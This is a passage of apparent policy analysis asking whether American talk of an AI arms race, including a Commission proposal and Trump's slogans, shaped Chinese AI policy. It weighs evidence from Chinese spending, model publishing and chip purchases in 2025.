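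The effect of talk alone is much harder to find. If the Commission's proposal or Trump's slogans had persuaded Chinese leaders to race, they would probably have raised spending on the largest models sharply after November 2024, merged laboratories or put them under state direction, stopped companies from publishing their best models, and bought every chip on offer. In 2025 they mostly did the opposite. They asked for wider use of AI, let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep publishing models, and turned away some Nvidia chips. The main exception, the travel advice, came just after R1 made DeepSeek famous, which is a more obvious reason for it.

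Chinese leaders may also have discounted the talk because they could see that Congress had not funded the program. Aschenbrenner had expected them to take AGI seriously when they saw huge American data centres and companies worth trillions of dollars, and both now exist. If Chinese policy does turn toward AGI, it will be hard to separate the effect of American speeches from that of American spending.

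Chinese specialists are aware of American talk of an AI arms race. In the week of the Commission's report, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2024) compiled a digest of foreign commentary, which summarises an American law professor's argument that Biden's AI memorandum would create a "military-AI complex" and intensify an arms race. In September 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote the remark as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold. An official in Beijing who read it could reasonably conclude that the United States meant to dominate China, even if Trump was thinking mainly of business.

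The best proof would be a party document that cites American plans for AGI as a reason for a Chinese program. If one exists, historians may wait decades to see it. Until then, the most useful sign would be a sudden change in what the government buys or allows companies to publish, especially if it came soon after an American announcement and a new model or chip control could not explain it.
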